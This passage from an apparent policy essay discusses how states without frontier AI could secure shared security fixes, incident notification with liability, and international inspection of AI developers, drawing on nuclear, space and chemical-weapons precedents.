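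### Shared security fixes

Fixes for widely used software already reach every country. A poor state also needs help with software that only it uses, and more time to install the fixes it receives.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has arranged a similar exchange for influenza. Indonesia could not make enough vaccine for itself, but manufacturers needed its samples of the bird flu virus. It stopped sharing them in early 2007 because companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford or obtain. In 2011 WHO members adopted a framework under which vaccine makers that receive samples sign contracts promising something in return, often about a tenth of their vaccine output in a pandemic.

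A developer of a restricted model could sign a similar contract. A tenth of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic promised for Project Glasswing would provide $10 million in credits for examining land registries, tax systems and hospital software in states that have no access. Each state's own response team would have to take part, because a list of flaws is dangerous if nobody can fix them. The contract would be fairly easy to enforce, since the state would know whether the help had arrived.

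Nobody has made this offer, though the moderator of a United Nations event asked participants how to achieve "fair global benefit sharing of AI in cybersecurity". The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a transatlantic forum to deal with tensions over frontier AI. The forum could help Europe but would leave out Kenya and Barbados.

National response teams would also gain from hearing about a fix before attackers do. Microsoft has given security companies advance information about its fixes since 2008, and in 2012 it expelled a Chinese company for breaking its confidentiality agreement. A programme with a hundred governments would leak more often. It would be safer to give the teams only a few days' notice and instructions for protecting their systems, without the details of the flaw.

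### Incident notice with liability

Australia waited 83 days for OpenAI to email it about Medicare. The Soviet Union also delayed disclosure after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and admitted the accident only after Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. By September, governments had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges a state to tell others promptly about an accident whose radiation may cross borders.

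The Soviet Union did not compensate other countries for Chernobyl, and no treaty in force obliged it to. Space law is stricter. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object is liable for any damage the object does on the ground, without proof of fault, even if a private company owns it. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up and received C$3 million in 1981. A similar rule for AI would let Barbados claim compensation from the United States, which would give the US government a good reason to supervise its developers.

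By December 2026 states had received only promises to work on the problem. The Paris signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and clarify liability, but a bank in Barbados would still have to find a court with jurisdiction and then collect any damages. Turner (2026), in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, expects disputes over AI systems to raise novel questions even where established legal principles apply. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks a global agreement would take years, but he argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that Brussels and Washington could act now by enforcing existing laws on AI and hacking, and by holding developers liable.

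Liability alone could make secrecy worse. Suppose an accident does $1 million of harm and the victim has a one-in-ten chance of discovering it without help. A developer that reports the accident pays $1 million. If it stays silent, it pays on average $100,000 plus a tenth of any fine for concealment. Reporting is cheaper only when that fine exceeds $9 million. The rule therefore needs a heavy penalty for silence and inspectors who can search old records for unreported accidents.

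Mottley's condition of sale would give Barbados some power over developers that want to sell there. It would not affect developers with no Barbadian customers, and others might leave a market of fewer than 300,000 people. Caribbean states could jointly ask for a deposit or insurance policy that pays victims anywhere in the region. Large markets could help more by requiring developers to carry insurance that covers foreign victims as well as their own citizens.

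### A seat in inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Støre uses as a comparison, gives non-nuclear states seats on its 35-member board, but its inspectors mostly check that those same states are not building bombs. Nuclear states submit only certain civilian sites to inspection. An exact copy for AI would inspect countries such as France and Kenya and leave oversight of the frontier developers to their own governments.

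The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better model because its inspectors monitored Russia and the United States as they destroyed their stockpiles. Its 41-member executive council has seats for every region. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, though none has. Governments may fear retaliation or be unwilling to accuse anyone without proof. Routine inspections would therefore be more useful to a small state than the right to demand an inspection of a powerful one.

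The Finnish and Norwegian signatories have asked for something like this, and OpenAI and Anthropic have supported an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The Paris Call promises independent evaluation but does not give foreign governments the right to send inspectors. Egypt's El Balad reported on 1 December that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had asked the AI Security Institute to offer its expertise to other countries. He also plans to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda in 2027. Sharing the institute's expertise could train future inspectors. But Britain and Canada agreed to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), and those reports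 may not go beyond those countries.

Caribbean governments already plan to take a joint position. Andrew Wheatley, Jamaica's science minister, says one position from the Caribbean Community would carry more weight than 15 separate ones, according to the Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026). A regional group could share a seat and send one well-trained specialist. Developers would worry that inspectors from countries with rival companies might steal trade secrets, so the agency would need to employ the inspectors itself and punish leaks. It could enforce inspection by refusing to certify any developer that kept its inspectors out, if large markets bought only certified models.

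### Why holders might refuse, and what could change their minds

Sceptics can point to what the holders have said and done. Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", and AP's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) lists competition with China and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a joint effort. Gill and Renata Dwan write, in an article cited by Berliner Zeitung, that neither Washington nor Beijing backed earlier central initiatives on AI safety.

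The holders also need less from other states than the nuclear powers did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on governments agreeing not to build a bomb, so the nuclear states had to offer them something in return. Most governments could not build a frontier model anyway, and a few chip-producing states could impose Belfield's licensing scheme on everyone else without their agreement. On this view, Barbados cannot get anything in return for its restraint, because it is not giving up anything the holders fear.

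Some parts of a limit depend more than others on the consent of other governments. A ban on publishing strong open models would fail if developers in France or elsewhere ignored it. Chip licensing depends on honest customs officials in the countries smugglers use, and a ceiling works only if every country that could host a hidden data centre admits inspectors. The United States and China could pressure each of these governments separately, but willing cooperation would take less effort and be more reliable.

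Non-frontier states with large markets can also trade access to them. Macron argued at Bridgetown that developers should have to accept the Paris principles in return for market access. In an article that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr similarly propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members jointly require pre-release tests and independent audits. A developer could give up a small market such as Barbados, but hardly all of these. Washington might respond with tariffs, and governments that already rely on American models would also hurt their own companies if the rules drove a developer out.

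Supply chains give a smaller number of states stronger leverage. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) describes minerals, energy and chip manufacturing as AI's "physical backbone", parts of which Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control. Researchers matter too, though they are more mobile than factories. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Uppsala University (2026) presents the case for pooling such resources to build a frontier model, which could give these countries an alternative to whatever terms the holders offer. They might not use that strength to help poorer states, since an exemption for themselves would be easier to win.

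The holders of frontier AI may be most willing to share security fixes and incident reports, since the main drawbacks for developers are the expense and some embarrassment. They would probably resist giving up the power to suspend a model. Companies may accept more than their governments, because foreign customers are less likely to trust a supplier that nobody outside its own country can inspect.

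Timing will also affect what other states can get. Resolution 984 came when the nuclear states wanted votes to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and non-nuclear states lost much of their bargaining power once they had agreed. An AI limit that expires after five years, as Finke proposes, would give states without frontier AI another chance to withhold consent if the holders have not kept their promises. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to have a common set of demands ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.
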